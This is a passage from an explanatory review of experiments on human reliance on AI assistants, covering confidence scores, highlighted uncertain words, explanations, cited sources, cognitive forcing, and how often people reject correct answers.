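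The experiment did not measure whether people followed health advice, and lower trust may have little effect on whether they do. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight graduate students who trusted teaching assistants more than AI but asked AI more often, because it was always available and would not make them feel stupid. One knew that AI makes mistakes but used it "way more than I probably should". Eight students are too few to generalise from, but Zhou and colleagues similarly found that people preferred AI to a web search when they were lonely and wanted to talk, whether or not they had read about the risks. The cards did reduce people's preference for AI for medical questions.

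### Showing uncertainty

Unlike a general warning, a confidence score for each answer might help the tenant decide whether to believe that answer. As with the doctor's 100 scans, the score improves people's judgement only if it widens the gap between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

Without help, people have little ability to tell an AI assistant's right answers from its wrong ones. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American users of generative AI a screenshot of one question and an assistant's answer. The question was about house plant care, simple physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were badly wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of the drug five times too high. On a five-point scale of accuracy, people rated the right answers 3.78 on average and the wrong ones 3.63.

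Some answers carried a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a cautious sentence. People rated answers marked as high confidence 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62, a difference about as large as the one between right and wrong answers. The researchers had assigned the signs without regard to whether the answer was right, so the experiment could not directly test how much accurate signs would help. But the signs had about the same effect on right and wrong answers, so if they had always been accurate, the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers would have roughly doubled, from 0.15 to 0.3 of a point, which is still small. Participants also had no decision to make, so they may have paid the signs less attention than someone about to take the drug would.

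When the researchers then revealed whether the answer was right, the confidence signs mattered much less. Trust rose by about half a point after a right answer and fell by 1.4 points after a wrong one. It fell most when the assistant had expressed high confidence in the wrong answer. A company that lets its assistant overstate its confidence therefore risks losing users' trust, but only if they find out about the mistakes.

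Users also disagree about what a confidence score means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29. Some took "85% confident" to mean that the answer had an 85 per cent chance of being right, while others thought it meant that 85 per cent of the answer was right. One thought high confidence meant the assistant had already double-checked the answer, so she would not need to.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detailed information about uncertainty would help. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with two possible answers, along with replies from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong. Participants could open links in the replies or search the web before answering. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other groups saw either a single score for the whole reply, a diagram with a score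 for each step of the reasoning, or highlighting on the words the model had been least certain about.

| Uncertainty display | Agreed with right replies | Agreed with wrong replies | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| One score per reply | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| One score per reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| Highlighted words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

Highlighting made people agree with the model about six points more often for both right and wrong replies, so it increased trust without improving discrimination. The single score appears to have narrowed the gap between agreement with right replies and agreement with wrong ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. People in every group got between 62 and 66 per cent of the questions right, compared with the 50 per cent they would have got by always agreeing with the model. They could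 therefore tell right replies from wrong ones to some extent, but none of the displays helped them do it.

People who saw the diagram also checked less, clicking on links for 32 per cent of the questions, compared with 56 per cent among people who saw no uncertainty information, and searching the web less often. They may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. Villavicencio and colleagues think the displays failed to improve accuracy partly because models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. The displays also differed in how they calculated uncertainty and how they looked, so the researchers cannot attribute the results to the amount of detail alone.

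In an earlier experiment, highlighting uncertain words had the opposite effect on trust, leading people to reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people logic questions from a law school admission test and asked them to estimate quantities from images. Besides highlighting, they tested adding a disclaimer to every reply and having the model imply its answer without stating it. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), all three methods reduced over-reliance in at least some cases but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after relying on the model when they should not have, or after not relying on it when they should have.

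The results may conflict because highlighting makes some readers suspicious of the marked words, while others notice that most of the reply is unmarked and feel reassured. Wording can matter just as much. Villavicencio and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

### Explanations and sources

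A language model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that adding explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Training a model to write smoother explanations without making it more accurate could therefore leave users worse off, by removing contradictions that help them avoid relying on wrong answers.

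In the same research, sources did better than explanations. They reduced over-reliance on wrong answers and increased appropriate reliance on right ones, which makes them the best candidate among these remedies for improving discrimination. But *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) notes that participants clicked on a source only 22 to 28 per cent of the time, and that the researchers had chosen sources with accurate information. Some of the benefit may have come from a source's reputation rather than its content. Outside the laboratory, an assistant may cite a poor source or misreport a good one, which would mislead someone who judges an answer by the name of its source.

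*Show me the evidence* tested what happens when people can read the evidence without leaving the page. The researchers gave 208 people eight claims to check, each with a verdict from a language model (Qwen2.5-14B), a certainty score and two documents they could open with a click. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. All participants had to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

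Participants named the documents as the most useful source of information, whether the model was right or wrong and whether or not they had an explanation. They consulted the documents less often when they had an explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed weak. People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while people who trusted it less tended to use the documents. Distrust may lead people to check the documents, or people who read the documents may have found reasons for distrust.

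The researchers first planned to ask whether each claim was true, with no time limit. In trial sessions, people read the documents and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and allowed five minutes per claim. The trials involved only a few people, but they raise a practical problem. Evidence is more useful for checking the assistant's verdict when a person has time to read all of it, but she may then not need the verdict. Short quotations from the source might help, and several people interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* asked for them.

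### Making people think first

Another approach is to change when people see the advice. *Cognitive forcing* makes them think before they can accept an answer, for instance by asking for their own answer first. In their review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing, second opinions, and explanations that set out a logical deduction among the remedies that improved reliance. Showing uncertainty had no effect, and neither did explanations based on examples or on the factors behind a decision. People also over-relied less when a right answer was worth more to them, which fits the effect of money in the film experiments.

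These findings are less certain than they look in a list. Each is based on only a few experiments, nearly all with people who had no expertise in the task, and about a third of the 22 experiments used a simulated AI. The best-known study of cognitive forcing, from 2021, reported that it reduced over-reliance, but a remedy can do that by making people less willing to accept any advice, including correct advice.

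Requiring people to ask for advice is not enough to make them think. In the film experiments, participants who had to request the model's answer did so for most questions, and they declined almost as rarely (2 per cent) as those who saw it automatically (1 per cent). These figures come from separate experiments, but the difference is tiny compared with the effect of having the model at all.

People who form their own judgment before consulting an AI system may still not become better judges. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether news headlines and their pictures were real or fake. They gave their own assessment, discussed it with an AI system, and later judged new items alone. Their accuracy rose by 21 per cent on average while they had the AI's help, but by the fourth week their accuracy without help had fallen by 15.3 per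 cent. The sample was small, but a one-hour experiment would have missed the decline.

### Rejecting right answers

Researchers have studied under-reliance less than over-reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance directly and 8 measured under-reliance. If a study leaves out under-reliance, a remedy that has only made people more suspicious can look successful.

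The available evidence shows that people often reject good advice. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, people who saw no uncertainty information rejected about 17 per cent of the correct replies. In Jones and colleagues' study, people who knew that a model had been right four times in a row still went against it a third of the time. Experts may do the same. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which Goh and colleagues gave complex case histories to doctors and to ChatGPT, and suggests that the doctors may have resisted ChatGPT's reasoning even when it was correct. They may also have lacked practice in using it.

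Over-reliance looks like the larger problem in many experiments partly because researchers include so many wrong answers. Half of the replies in the medical experiment were wrong, and people accepted 52 per cent of those. Suppose instead that an assistant is right 90 per cent of the time and that people accept and reject its answers at the same rates as in that experiment. Out of 1,000 answers, they would accept about 52 wrong ones and reject about 156 right ones. In practice, people would probably accept more answers from a better assistant, but under-reliance could still easily be the more common mistake.

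This affects which remedies are worth using. If a warning made people ten percentage points less likely to accept any answer from this assistant, they would reject 10 more wrong answers and 90 more right ones. The warning would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may be true for questions about drug doses but probably not for questions about house plants.
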